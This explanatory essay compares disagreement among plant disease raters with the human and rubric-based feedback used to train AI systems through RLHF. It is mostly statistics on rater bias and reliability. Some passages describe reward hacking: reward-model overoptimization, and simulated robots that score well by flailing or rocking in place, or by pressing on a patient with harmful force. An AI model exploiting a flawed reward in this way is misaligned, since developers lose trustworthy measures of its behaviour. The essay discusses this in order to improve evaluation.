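# What Disagreement Among Expert Plant Disease Raters Implies for Human Feedback as Ground Truth in AI

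## How plant disease is rated and how human ratings train AI

Phytopathometry is the measurement of plant disease and the study of how well that measurement works. Raters still usually measure disease by eye, estimating how much of a leaf, a fruit or a whole plant is diseased. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on similar judgements when they ask people to score an AI system's outputs, or to choose between two of them, and use this human feedback to train and grade the system. The raters in both fields are often experts, and experts often disagree about the same item. Plant pathologists have studied such disagreement for more than fifty years and can often check a rater's estimate against a measured value. AI developers seldom have such a value, and they commonly treat the experts' combined judgement as the truth.

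### Rating a diseased leaf

A rater assessing a soybean leaf for rust, a fungal disease that leaves dead and yellowed patches, first has to decide where healthy tissue ends and diseased tissue begins. Making this judgment for each leaf is enough to measure incidence, the proportion of leaves that are diseased. Severity, the percentage of the leaf surface showing disease, is harder to estimate because the rater must add up scattered patches by eye and compare the total with the whole leaf. Raters record severity either as the nearest percentage or as a class on a scale that divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into bands, such as the 12-class Horsfall-Barratt scale of 1945.

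Researchers, agronomists, growers and breeders all use severity ratings. A researcher testing a fungicide compares severity on sprayed and unsprayed plots, and poor ratings can make a product that works look ineffective. This is a type II error, and *From visual estimates to fully automated sensor-based measurements of plant disease severity* (2020) lists several experiments and simulations in which disease assessment led to it. Agronomists relate severity to lost yield, and a grower may decide whether to spray by a severity threshold. Breeders use severity to pick resistant plants, and the way they measure disease can matter a good deal. *Plant disease severity estimated visually* (Bock, Chiang and Del Ponte, 2021) cites a search by Jackson and colleagues (2007) for the genes that protect oats against crown rust. The analysis accounted for 41% of the variation between plants when raters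 judged the disease by eye, 52% with image analysis, and 64% when a DNA test measured the fungus itself.

Bock and colleagues split the history of plant disease rating at 1970. In 1892 Nathan Cobb had published diagrams of wheat rust at five levels, from 1 to 50 percent, as a guide for raters. Over the next eight decades pathologists added many more scales and diagrams and assumed that these helped, but they had no basis for checking how accurate the estimates were. This began to change in the mid-1960s, when the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations recognised that estimating crop loss required standard methods that different raters could reproduce. In 1970 Kranz published 200 raters' estimates of disease on 25 model leaves, with the lowest and highest estimate for each leaf and the size of the errors. Researchers have since measured error directly and found, for example,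 that raters favour round numbers and overestimate disease made up of many small spots. The actual value against which they compare estimates now usually comes from image analysis, in which software counts the pixels that look like diseased tissue.

### What makes a rating good

The online teaching text *Reliability and accuracy* contains a small data set that is enough to explain the vocabulary. Four raters estimated rust severity on 20 soybean leaves, and image analysis supplied the actual values. Five of the leaves, and the averages over all 20, look like this (in percent):

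| Leaf | Actual value | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 14 | 23.6 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 17 | 25.8 | 19 | 53 | 33 | 38 |
| 18 | 26.0 | 17 | 6.8 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 15 |
| Average of all 20 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 11.1 |

Accuracy is how close a rating is to the actual value. On leaf 14, rater 1 is the most accurate of the four, though the rating is still more than four points too low.

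Rater 2 looks excellent on average, at 15.8 against 16.5. But leaves 17 and 18 are almost equally diseased, and rater 2 put one at 53 percent and the other at 6.8. What rater 2 lacks is precision, meaning that the estimates scatter widely around the rater's own trend. (The teaching text also uses the word for the spread between different raters, which is a separate matter.)

Rater 1 has a different fault. The estimates were never off by much more than two points on the three least diseased leaves, but they were 7 to 11 points too low on the five most diseased. This is a systematic bias, an error in one direction that grows with the actual value. The teaching text illustrates constant bias, which stays the same size, by plotting an invented rater who is ten points too high on every leaf, rating a healthy leaf at 10 percent and a leaf with 60 percent disease at 70. Because that rater is perfectly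 precise but always wrong, accuracy must require low bias as well as good precision. Plant pathologists often combine the two in a single number, the concordance coefficient.

Working out any of this requires the column of actual values. Reliability, as Bock and colleagues point out, doesn't involve the actual values, because it measures only how closely ratings agree with each other. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same leaves. Intra-rater reliability is how closely one rater's ratings agree when he or she rates the same leaves again.

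Consistently accurate raters must agree with one another, but leaf 14 shows that raters can also agree on a wrong value. Raters 2, 3 and 4 are within one point of each other, and all three gave less than half the actual value. Someone who saw only the four ratings would probably settle on 10, the majority view, or 12, the average, and would suspect rater 1 of carelessness, even though rater 1 was the closest. If the other three gave the same answers a week later, their intra-rater reliability on this leaf would be perfect, but their error would be unchanged.

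All four raters underestimated disease on average, so this leaf was not an exception. Bock and colleagues report that most raters elsewhere overestimate it, especially when there is little disease. The direction of the error matters less than the fact that raters share it, because adding more raters with the same bias does not cancel it.

### From human choices to a training signal

The best-known use of human ratings in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a score, and changes to earn higher scores. Chatbot answers are hard to score because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in September 2026, describes the basic method in three steps.

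1. Developers take a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, and train it on examples of questions and answers until it can follow instructions.
2. They show people a prompt with two or more answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
3. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

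In the third step, no person looks at the answers. The language model learns from the reward model, which imitates the raters, so the raters' systematic errors can pass through to the final system.

The link between choices and scores is a short formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

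When the scores are equal, P is 50%. It rises to 73% when A leads by one point and to 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether a choice was correct. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair of answers, training on that pair alone would move the two scores to one point apart, whether the minority misread the question or belong to a different school of thought.

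Unlike a leaf rating, a choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. A rater who scores every leaf ten points too high would still correctly say which of two leaves is sicker, and choosing between two answers removes a constant bias in the same way. It does not remove a preference for long or confident-sounding answers, because that preference favours one of the two. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only the better of those offered, which means both may be wrong.

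He treats the reward model as a proxy for the quality that developers want. When training optimizes too strongly for this proxy, he explains, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Rating errors are therefore more dangerous here than in a fungicide trial, which records an error once, because reinforcement learning pushes the system towards anything that scores well, including errors.

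### Rubrics, automated graders and expert graders

Much of the feedback in current training comes from AI models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI judgement costs less than a cent. The mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is unknown. As a rule of thumb, he calls human data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data low-noise and high-bias. The soybean leaf ratings give some reason to doubt that human data is low-bias, since the raters' errors tended to go in the same direction. They cannot show whether people who rate AI answers share errors to the same degree.

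A growing share of AI feedback works through rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often written for one particular prompt. In an example that Lambert reprints, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, and the criteria include whether the answer names exactly five and whether it is well organised. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual calculation. A grader, typically another language model, scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum

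reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where each s is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. If "exactly five" has weight 3 and "well organised" has weight 1, a response that fully meets the first and half meets the second earns 3.5.

With rubrics, experts contribute before grading begins. The experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. Four fifths of the prompts were used for training and the rest for validation. A language model graded the answers, and its score was the reward. After training, the average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain is modest, and the researchers had also used those prompts to select the best version of the model. A check with new answers and a different grader also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), experts were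 less directly involved. Because human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from existing reference answers.

Raters still disagree when a rubric breaks the judgement into parts. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader that could mark a criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. Grading models agreed less with human experts, and with each other, on "partially satisfied". For criteria describing something desirable, the developers therefore counted a partial success as a failure. This gives a cleaner signal, and they report that it sped up training. It also makes the ratings more reliable, but as leaf 14 shows, more reliable ratings may or may not be nearer the truth.

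Experts also grade finished systems. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared deliverables without being told which came from a person and which from a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. Both percentages measure agreement between raters, not how often the preferred work was in fact better, and it is hard to say what could measure that for a legal memo or a sales presentation.

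### What may count as the truth

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) write that these methods assume developers can get a valid signal of what an AI system should do by combining human judgements in a suitable way. They add that developers rarely test this assumption, and rarely report reliability when they have measured it. In their study, three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from raters and error, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings coherently, but their explanations conflicted with one another.

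When experts disagree, a developer might treat the average rating, the majority rating or the most experienced rater's judgment as the truth, though someone may also argue that there is no single truth to find. For leaf 14, image analysis gives the answer as 23.6 percent, and neither the majority nor the average comes near it. There is no comparable measurement for the psychiatrists. In remote sensing of crops, "ground truth" means the actual values against which a measurement is checked, while in AI evaluation it often means the human ratings themselves.

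Plant pathology is informative because trained people judge something visible, and researchers can often find out afterwards who was right, how far off the others were, and what improved accuracy. AI developers can learn from it how far agreement among raters may mislead, even when they are judging something simple.

Applying findings about leaf ratings to ratings of AI answers is an inference, and it has limits. Disease severity is one physical quantity, but the quality of an answer includes correctness, tone and safety, which two competent experts can weigh differently without either making a mistake. Even plant pathologists cannot always rely on a measured area, because the symptoms of some diseases, such as cassava mosaic disease, are hard to express as a percentage of the leaf. A leaf rater's error is measured in percentage points, which have no obvious equivalent in a choice between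 two replies to someone in a crisis.

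## Deciding what the ratings should measure and whether a true value exists

Citrus canker, a bacterial disease, leaves dead spots with yellow edges on a grapefruit leaf. A rater can count the spots, estimate how much of the leaf is dead, or estimate how much is dead or yellowed. A rater who is right about one of these quantities will look wrong if checked against another. Anyone who collects ratings, of leaves or of AI answers, therefore has to choose the quantity first. The choice also determines how the ratings can be checked, because some quantities can be measured, while for others the ratings can only be compared with more opinions.

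### How image analysis produces an actual value

Image analysis starts from a photograph or scan. Software sorts every pixel into background, healthy tissue or diseased tissue, and then calculates

severity = 100 × diseased pixels / (diseased pixels + healthy pixels)

*From visual estimates to fully automated sensor-based measurements of plant disease severity* illustrates this with a pecan leaflet that has scab, a fungal disease. One picture shows the leaflet cut out from its background, the next shows only the diseased patches, and the resulting severity is 30.14 percent.

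Reporting severity to two decimals overstates the method's certainty, because a person has to define what diseased tissue looks like. The online teaching text *Measuring foliar severity* describes the procedure using a program named pliman. The user copies small patches of background, healthy leaf and lesion from a few photographs, or clicks on examples of each, and the program sorts the remaining pixels by these sample colours. The user then checks the result by eye and changes the samples if the program has misclassified healthy tissue. Different samples give different severities. In a test of pliman, three researchers prepared sample colours independently, and a set combining all three did better than the separate sets.

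Judgement matters most at the edges of a lesion, where diseased tissue may fade gradually into green and the rater has to decide where the disease ends. Shadows and leaf veins can look like symptoms, glare can hide symptoms, and a second disorder on the same leaf can make the disease harder to judge. Annotators can disagree even about the outline of a whole plant. *A time-resolved image-environment dataset for tatsoi growth monitoring and intelligent phytoprotection benchmarking* describes photographs of tatsoi, a leafy vegetable, on which two annotators separately traced the plant's canopy. The share of the total outlined area that fell inside both outlines averaged 84% and ranged from 73% to 93% across 120 images.

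The teaching text compares two programs' severity measurements on ten soybean leaves with rust. Pliman measured one leaf at 29.2 percent and another at 7.0, while an older program, QUANT, measured them at 24 and 10. The average gap was a little over two points, yet the concordance coefficient was above 0.99, because a few points are small when leaves range from almost healthy to nearly 80 percent diseased. The coefficient can be this high even when the uncertainty is large enough to matter for a single leaf. On soybean leaf 14, the closest of the four raters was 4.6 points too low. Two programs can differ by that much on a leaf of similar severity, so it is hard to be sure this rater made an error. The other three were about 14 points too low, and no plausible choice of colours is likely to explain a gap that large.

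Bock, Parker and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Rating and the Use of Image Analysis for Assessing Different Symptoms*, tested how well image analysis of citrus canker reproduces its own results. They assessed images of 210 grapefruit leaves twice by image analysis, and three raters also assessed them twice by eye. The correlations between the first and second assessments were:

| Quantity | Image analysis | Three raters |
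|---|---|---|
| Number of lesions | 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Percentage of leaf dead or yellowed | 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| Percentage of leaf dead | 0.96 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

Image analysis was more repeatable than every rater on all three quantities. The raters were much less consistent about dead tissue than about the number of lesions, and only for dead tissue was there a statistically significant difference between raters. This is a reason to ask raters something they can answer consistently, as long as it is still what the researcher needs to know. A lesion count would be a poor substitute for diseased area if the lesions varied greatly in size.

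Image analysis can be highly repeatable and still be wrong, since a program with badly chosen colours would make the same mistake every time. Plant pathologists often word this carefully. Bock and colleagues put "true" in quotation marks in the 2008 paper, and *A comparison between visual estimates and image analysis measurements* (El Jarroudi, Kouadio and colleagues, 2015) calls its figures for diseased wheat leaves "assumed actual values".

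Automating the measurement can make it much worse. Bock, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Image Analysis of the Severity of Foliar Citrus Canker Symptoms*, compared automated measurements with true values on five samples of 50 to 200 leaves. When they set the colour thresholds on some of the leaves and applied them to the rest, the concordance coefficient ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, hardly better than the raters' range of 0.30 to 0.94. When they first replaced each leaf's healthy colour with a standard colour, which took about 20 seconds per image, the coefficient ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. Software measurements therefore can't be assumed to be true values, because their accuracy depends on how carefully diseased tissue was separated from healthy tissue on those particular leaves.

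### References made by experts

Some plant pathologists have had no measured area of disease and have used an expert's judgement instead. According to a 2021 review by Bock and colleagues, O'Brien and van Bruggen (1992) compared scales with 7, 10 and 12 classes for rating corky root, a disease of lettuce, and concluded that none was the most accurate and precise overall. Bock and colleagues note that the actual values were "merely" expert visual estimates. The study could therefore measure only how far ratings on each scale were from the experts' own. Other researchers had found that people overestimate disease on simulated roots. If the lettuce experts did so too, a scale that encouraged overestimation would have looked accurate, and the data could not have revealed the error.

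A more recent reference of this kind comes from research on tar spot, a fungal disease of corn that forms small black structures called stromata on the leaf. For *Contour-Based Detection and Quantification of Tar Spot Stromata* (2021), Lee, Na and colleagues cut images of six leaves into 1,130 squares. Two experienced raters clicked on the centre of everything they took for a stroma, and the researchers used the clicks as "reference ground truth" to test a counting algorithm. They then grouped the counts into five classes and calculated weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.95 between the two raters and 0.83 between the algorithm and each rater.

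This reference seems better than the lettuce one, because two people produced it independently and we know how closely they agreed. But it doesn't prove that the black spots were stromata. If the algorithm marked a spot that the rater had not clicked, the analysis counted a false detection even if the algorithm was right. Someone could presumably check a doubtful spot under a microscope, but most people who rate AI answers have no comparable option.

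Experts don't always agree this well when they mark images. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, 38% of the lesions that one annotator identified were marked by neither of the others. When two annotators outlined the same lesion, they disagreed on half the pixels. The disagreement mattered less for grading the overall severity of the eye disease, so a reference that is too rough for measuring lesions may still be good enough for a coarser question.

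When raters agree, people may also skip checking whether the labels are correct. *A curated dataset of 3,477 high-resolution Grapevine (Vitis vinifera) leaf images* describes disease labels that come mainly from one expert. The researchers tested inter-rater and intra-rater agreement on part of the data, found it very good, and concluded that the labels are consistent throughout. That conclusion is fair, but a program trained on these labels will learn the expert's mistakes along with the correct diagnoses, and a test on other labels from the same expert would count the copied mistakes as correct.

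### Diseases without an area, and leaves that anyone can count

Cassava mosaic disease and huanglongbing, a disease of citrus, don't form patches that raters could measure, so they choose the class whose written description fits the plant best. The classes run from healthy to very sick, but nobody knows whether the step from class 1 to class 2 is the same increase in disease as the step from 3 to 4. *From visual estimates to fully automated sensor-based measurements of plant disease severity* therefore advises against averaging such scores. For the same reason, "half a class too high" is not a meaningful amount of bias. Researchers can still compute how often raters choose the same class and how many classes apart they are when they don't. They could also measure the amount of virus or bacteria in the plant, but this is a different quantity, since a plant may carry a lot of virus and have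 only mild symptoms.

Leaf counting is a much simpler case. A plant has a definite number of leaves, whoever counts them. People who count from photographs still disagree, because leaves overlap and the youngest are tiny, but someone can check the plant itself to find out who was right. The only convention needed is a rule for when an emerging leaf counts as a leaf. Once that rule is set, bias and precision can be measured directly, in units of leaves.

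Scores for AI answers usually resemble the cassava scale more than the leaf count. An answer rated 4 out of 5 for helpfulness is presumably better than one rated 2, but it isn't twice as helpful, and the distance between a 2 and a 3 may differ from rater to rater.

### Four kinds of feedback task

The plant disease cases suggest sorting feedback tasks by what could show that a rater was wrong. The division below is an inference from those cases, not an established scheme, and the examples are only illustrations.

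| What could show a rater to be wrong | Example | Statistics a developer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| A check that is possible now | Does the answer name exactly five artefacts, as the user asked? | Share of correct ratings, with wrong passes and wrong failures counted separately; for numerical ratings, also bias, precision and the concordance coefficient |
| A later outcome | How likely is rust in this field to pass the spraying threshold within two weeks? | The same statistics, but only after a delay and only where the outcome is known; for probabilities, the average squared error |
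| A panel with more time, expertise or information | Does this summary of a contract leave out an important clause? | Bias and error relative to the panel, reported together with the panel's own reliability |
| Nothing beyond a well-justified view | Is this reply to a bereaved person too blunt? | Inter-rater and intra-rater reliability, but no accuracy or bias |

Where ratings can be checked now, a single accuracy percentage can mislead. If 90% of answers meet the criterion, a rater who passes every answer is right 90% of the time but catches none of the failures. When raters choose between two answers, the developer can compute how often they pick the correct one and whether their wrong picks share a bias, such as favouring the longer answer. Human raters are least necessary for these tasks, because software can often do the check. The tasks are still useful for testing raters, although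 a person who counts artefacts reliably may have poor judgement about tone.

Outcomes are noisy evidence of a forecast's quality. When a well-founded forecast gives rust a 70% chance, the rust still fails to appear three times in ten, so one failure is little evidence about whoever made or approved the forecast. The forecast's squared error is 0.09 if the rust comes and 0.49 if it doesn't, and only the average over many forecasts is informative. Acting on a forecast can also remove the evidence, since a grower who sprays because of it never learns whether rust would have developed without the spray.

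Comparing raters with a panel can also rank a less accurate rater above a more accurate one. Suppose the panel is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect rater would agree with it on 90% of them and seem wrong on the other 10%. A rater who is right as often as the panel, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, would agree with it 82% of the time (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong). A rater who makes exactly the panel's mistakes would agree with it every time and so look better than the perfect rater.

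A panel of more senior people who share the raters' habits is therefore a weak reference. The panel needs something the raters lacked, such as the full contract or several more hours, and even that may not be enough. The experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* study took their time over each comparison and still often disagreed.

If a question has no answer beyond a well-justified view, as may be true of much that the psychiatrists rated in the mental health study, a rater's distance from the average measures disagreement with colleagues, not error. Raters can still misread the reply or contradict themselves a week later, and a developer can check for both without deciding whose view of bluntness is correct.

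A single answer often raises several of these questions at once. In the museum curator's request, anyone can count the five artefacts and check a catalogue to confirm that they exist. Judging whether they are obscure enough probably takes a specialist, and whether the answer is well organised is largely a matter of opinion. One overall score from 1 to 10 combines these judgments, so nobody can check even the part of the score that rests on facts. It seems better to collect separate ratings for parts that can be checked in different ways, even if the developer combines them afterwards.

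### When the reference is wrong

Simulated robots ought to be an easy case, because the simulator records every position, speed and force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, examines systems in which a language model writes the reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. The researchers wanted to know whether robots with high scores on standard benchmarks were also doing what people intended. Two of them rated 257 video clips on a five-point scale for how fully the robot had completed its task, without knowing which method had produced which clip. They then compared the ratings with benchmark scores for the same filmed episodes. With both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the results were:

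| Domain | Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons, moves objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a person | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid robot walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

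The rank correlation is 1 when people and the benchmark put the clips in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The averages suggest a different problem in each of the last two domains. Anyone who treated the benchmark score as the true value would instead conclude that people judge drawers well and humanoids badly.

In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool touched its target. The benchmark used the simulator's record of contact and force, so its scores are more believable on whether contact occurred.

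On HumanoidBench the raters were much harsher, and the benchmark was at fault. Its formula for walking rewards upright posture and forward speed, and robots earned high scores by flailing. Of 67 learned behaviours, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters might have been too strict, so the researchers wrote two simple control programs, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned a comparable reward. This is the best evidence in the study that the reference was wrong, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. Developers can test other references the same way, by making plainly bad outputs and checking whether they score well against the reference. Similarly, a plant pathologist could run image analysis on a healthy leaf with shadows across it to see whether it reports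 disease.

The correlation of 0.26 is weaker evidence. Nearly all the humanoid clips got low ratings, and with so little variation a correlation tends to be low whoever is right. The domain also had only two tasks. The Assistax figure is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. Both raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study. On the clips they both rated, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness (whether the robot did the task in the way the rater expected). Their ratings are good enough for deciding whether a robot that rocks in place is walking, but they would be a poor reference for how natural a drawer-opening arm looks.

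Assistax also had a faulty reward. One robot scored well on scratching an itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A video can hardly show such a force, so watching more closely probably would not have helped. Having a second reference did help, because a separate Assistax score, designed to reflect human preferences, rated the behaviour poorly.

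A faulty benchmark also makes automated raters harder to evaluate. The researchers found that an AI model judging the clips deviated from the benchmark by about 0.42 on high-scoring clips, while people deviated by about 0.23. They conclude that the AI judge is least reliable on good performances. This may well be right, since people came much closer to the same benchmark. But some of those high scores went to robots that were not really walking, and disagreeing with such a score is not an error.

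References have failed in plant pathology too. In the 2009 citrus canker study, image analysis with fixed thresholds did far worse on some samples than the best raters did on others, and a laboratory that trusted the software might have blamed its raters for the difference. Bock and colleagues could detect the fault because they had true values for the same leaves. The robot researchers had no better measurement of walking and had to rely on what people mean by the word. Most developers who collect expert feedback will also lack a better measurement, so when ratings and a reference disagree, they should look at the items themselves before correcting the raters. When the robot researchers looked at their clips, they found that some camera angles hid the outcome, and they rendered those clips again. They also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate.

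## Measuring how far each rater is off

When actual values exist, the simplest way to judge a rater is to average the size of the errors in percentage points. This average doesn't show how much of the error comes from bias, which a researcher could correct for, and how much comes from scatter, which no correction removes. Plant pathologists separate the two with the concordance coefficient, which Lin published in 1989.

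### The concordance coefficient

The formula in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* is

ρc = 2Sxy / (Sx² + Sy² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where x stands for the actual values and y for one rater's estimates. Sx² and Sy² are their variances (the average squared distance from the mean), x̄ and ȳ are their means, and Sxy is the covariance, which is large when the estimates rise with the actual values. The coefficient is 1 only if every estimate equals the actual value. It is near 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when the rater tends to give sicker leaves lower estimates.

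For rater 3 of the four soybean raters, the calculation is

ρc = 2 × 46.54 / (68.15 + 56.03 + 1.79²) = 0.73

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the product of the two standard deviations, Sx and Sy, splits the coefficient into two factors:

ρc = r × Cb, where Cb = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

The first factor, r, is the ordinary correlation between estimates and actual values, and it measures precision. The second, Cb, corrects for bias and depends on a scale shift and a location shift. The scale shift, v = Sy / Sx, is 1 when the estimates are as spread out as the actual values. The location shift, u = (ȳ − x̄) / √(SxSy), is 0 when the two means are equal. When v = 1 and u = 0, Cb is 1, so the concordance equals r.

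These are the results of applying the formulas to the 20 leaves in *Reliability and accuracy*. The last column is the root mean square error, a typical error in percentage points that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Rater | r | Scale shift v | Location shift u | Cb | ρc | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.61 | −0.07 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 10.8 |
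| 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 | −0.23 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 8.3 |

Raters 1 and 4 have almost the same concordance for different reasons. Rater 1 is the most precise of the four but also the most biased, reporting roughly 64% of the actual severity at all levels of disease. Rescaling and shifting rater 1's estimates to match the mean and spread of the actual values would raise the concordance to 0.87, the best in the group. That figure is slightly optimistic because the correction is fitted and tested on the same 20 leaves. The same correction would raise rater 2's concordance only to 0.58.

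Rater 2's scale shift of 1.61 comes from erratic estimates rather than a strong systematic bias. A line fitted through the estimates rises by 0.94 points for every point of actual severity, which is close to the ideal of 1. Since a scale shift far from 1 can come from scatter as well as bias, it is worth plotting a rater's estimates before telling the rater to aim lower on sick leaves.

Papers differ in what they mean by "accuracy", which can mislead anyone comparing them. *The Effect of Horsfall-Barratt Category Size on the Accuracy and Reliability* (Bock, Wood and colleagues, 2013) uses the word for Cb alone, as does the manual of the statistics program MedCalc. By that definition, rater 2 is the second most accurate of the four, despite having the largest errors. *Disease severity estimates* (Bock, El Jarroudi and colleagues, 2015) uses it for ρc, as most plant pathologists now do. Code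 also needs checking, because the teaching text in one place calculates "precision" by multiplying ρc by Cb instead of dividing by it, which would give rater 2 a precision of 0.47 instead of 0.58.

Bock and colleagues suggest in their 2021 review that a rater with a coefficient of about 0.90 or above may count as accurate, though they admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Raters with training or reference pictures usually reach 0.85 to 0.95, and some with neither score 0.60 or less. Statisticians also disagree about the labels. Altman accepts 0.90, while McBride calls anything below 0.90 poor and reserves "substantial" for 0.95 and up. None of the soybean raters reached 0.90, partly because of the choice of leaves, as explained below.

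### What the intraclass correlation can and cannot detect

Without actual values, a researcher can still compute the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For ratings, the variance of interest is the variance between items. There are two main versions, and they differ in how they treat a rater who is generally higher or lower than the others:

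absolute agreement = items / (items + raters + rest)

consistency = items / (items + rest)

Each word stands for a variance. "Raters" is the variance of the raters' general levels, and "rest" is everything left over. In the 80 soybean estimates, these variances are about 61 for leaves, 6 for raters and 27 for the rest, so absolute agreement is 0.65 and consistency is 0.69. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, because consistency clearly above absolute agreement indicates bias. The soybean raters' averages showed that they do differ in level.

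This is the raters' bias relative to one another. If all four had reported half of each value they gave, both versions of the ICC would stay the same, because every variance would shrink by the same factor. But Rater 3's concordance with the actual values would fall from 0.73 to 0.28.

Comparing raters in pairs gives more detail but still doesn't show which rater is right. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Intra-rater Repeatability, and Inter-rater Reliability of Disease Assessment Systems*, Nutter, Gleason and colleagues (1993) had four raters estimate dollar spot, a fungal disease of turf grass. For each pair, they fitted a line relating one rater's estimates to the other's. If two raters agreed, the line would have a slope of 1 and pass through the origin. The slope differed significantly from 1 in all six pairs, which Nutter and colleagues interpret as systematic bias between the raters. In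 two pairs the line did not pass through the origin, which indicates constant bias. Scatter in one rater's estimates also flattens the line, so a slope slightly below 1 is weak evidence of bias. A developer who collects numerical scores for AI answers could use the same comparison to check whether one rater is harsher than another, as long as both score the same answers.

### Experienced raters and pecan scab

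The 2013 study by Bock and colleagues is unusually informative about experts because it breaks down their accuracy by disease severity. The researchers prepared two sets of 38 images of pecan fruit valves, the segments of the husk around the nut, with scab covering between 1 and about 70 percent of the surface. They used image analysis to measure the actual percentages. Five experienced raters, aged 48 to 63, assessed both sets. All had trained in plant pathology or entomology and had more than 15 years' practice assessing disease and pest damage. Ten novices aged 17 to 19, who had never assessed plant disease, each rated one set, in two groups of five. Everyone received the same spoken instructions and a reference sheet just beforehand. The raters also used the Horsfall-Barratt scale, which brought no overall improvement, and the results below are for their estimates to the nearest percent.

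On the first set, the experienced raters' average estimates were as follows (in percent):

| | Lightly diseased (0 to 6%) | Moderately diseased (6 to 25%) | Heavily diseased (25 to 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 3.6 | 13.0 | 46.5 |
| Rater 11 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 36.6 |
| Rater 12 | 13.9 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Rater 13 | 7.5 | 18.3 | 52.6 |
| Rater 14 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Rater 15 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 56.0 |

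For the same lightly diseased fruit, one expert reported four times as much scab as another. A rater's error at one level of disease also did not predict their error at another. Rater 11 was almost exactly right on lightly diseased fruit but ten points too low on heavily diseased fruit, while rater 14 was far too high on lightly diseased fruit and nearly perfect on heavily diseased fruit. Anyone who chose between them by testing only one kind of fruit would have chosen the wrong rater for the other kind.

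A rater's bias may also change between occasions. The lightly diseased fruit in the second set averaged 3.8 percent, and the same five raters' estimates averaged 3.7, 5.9, 4.3, 9.1 and 5.5. The rater who averaged 13.9 on the first set averaged at most 9.1 on the second, so a correction based on the first set would have overcorrected that rater's estimates.

Long experience helped on average. Measured by concordance, the experienced group did better than the novices in every range:

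| Raters | Image set | 0 to 6% | 6 to 25% | 25 to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | First | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Experienced | Second | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Novices | First | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Novices | Second | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

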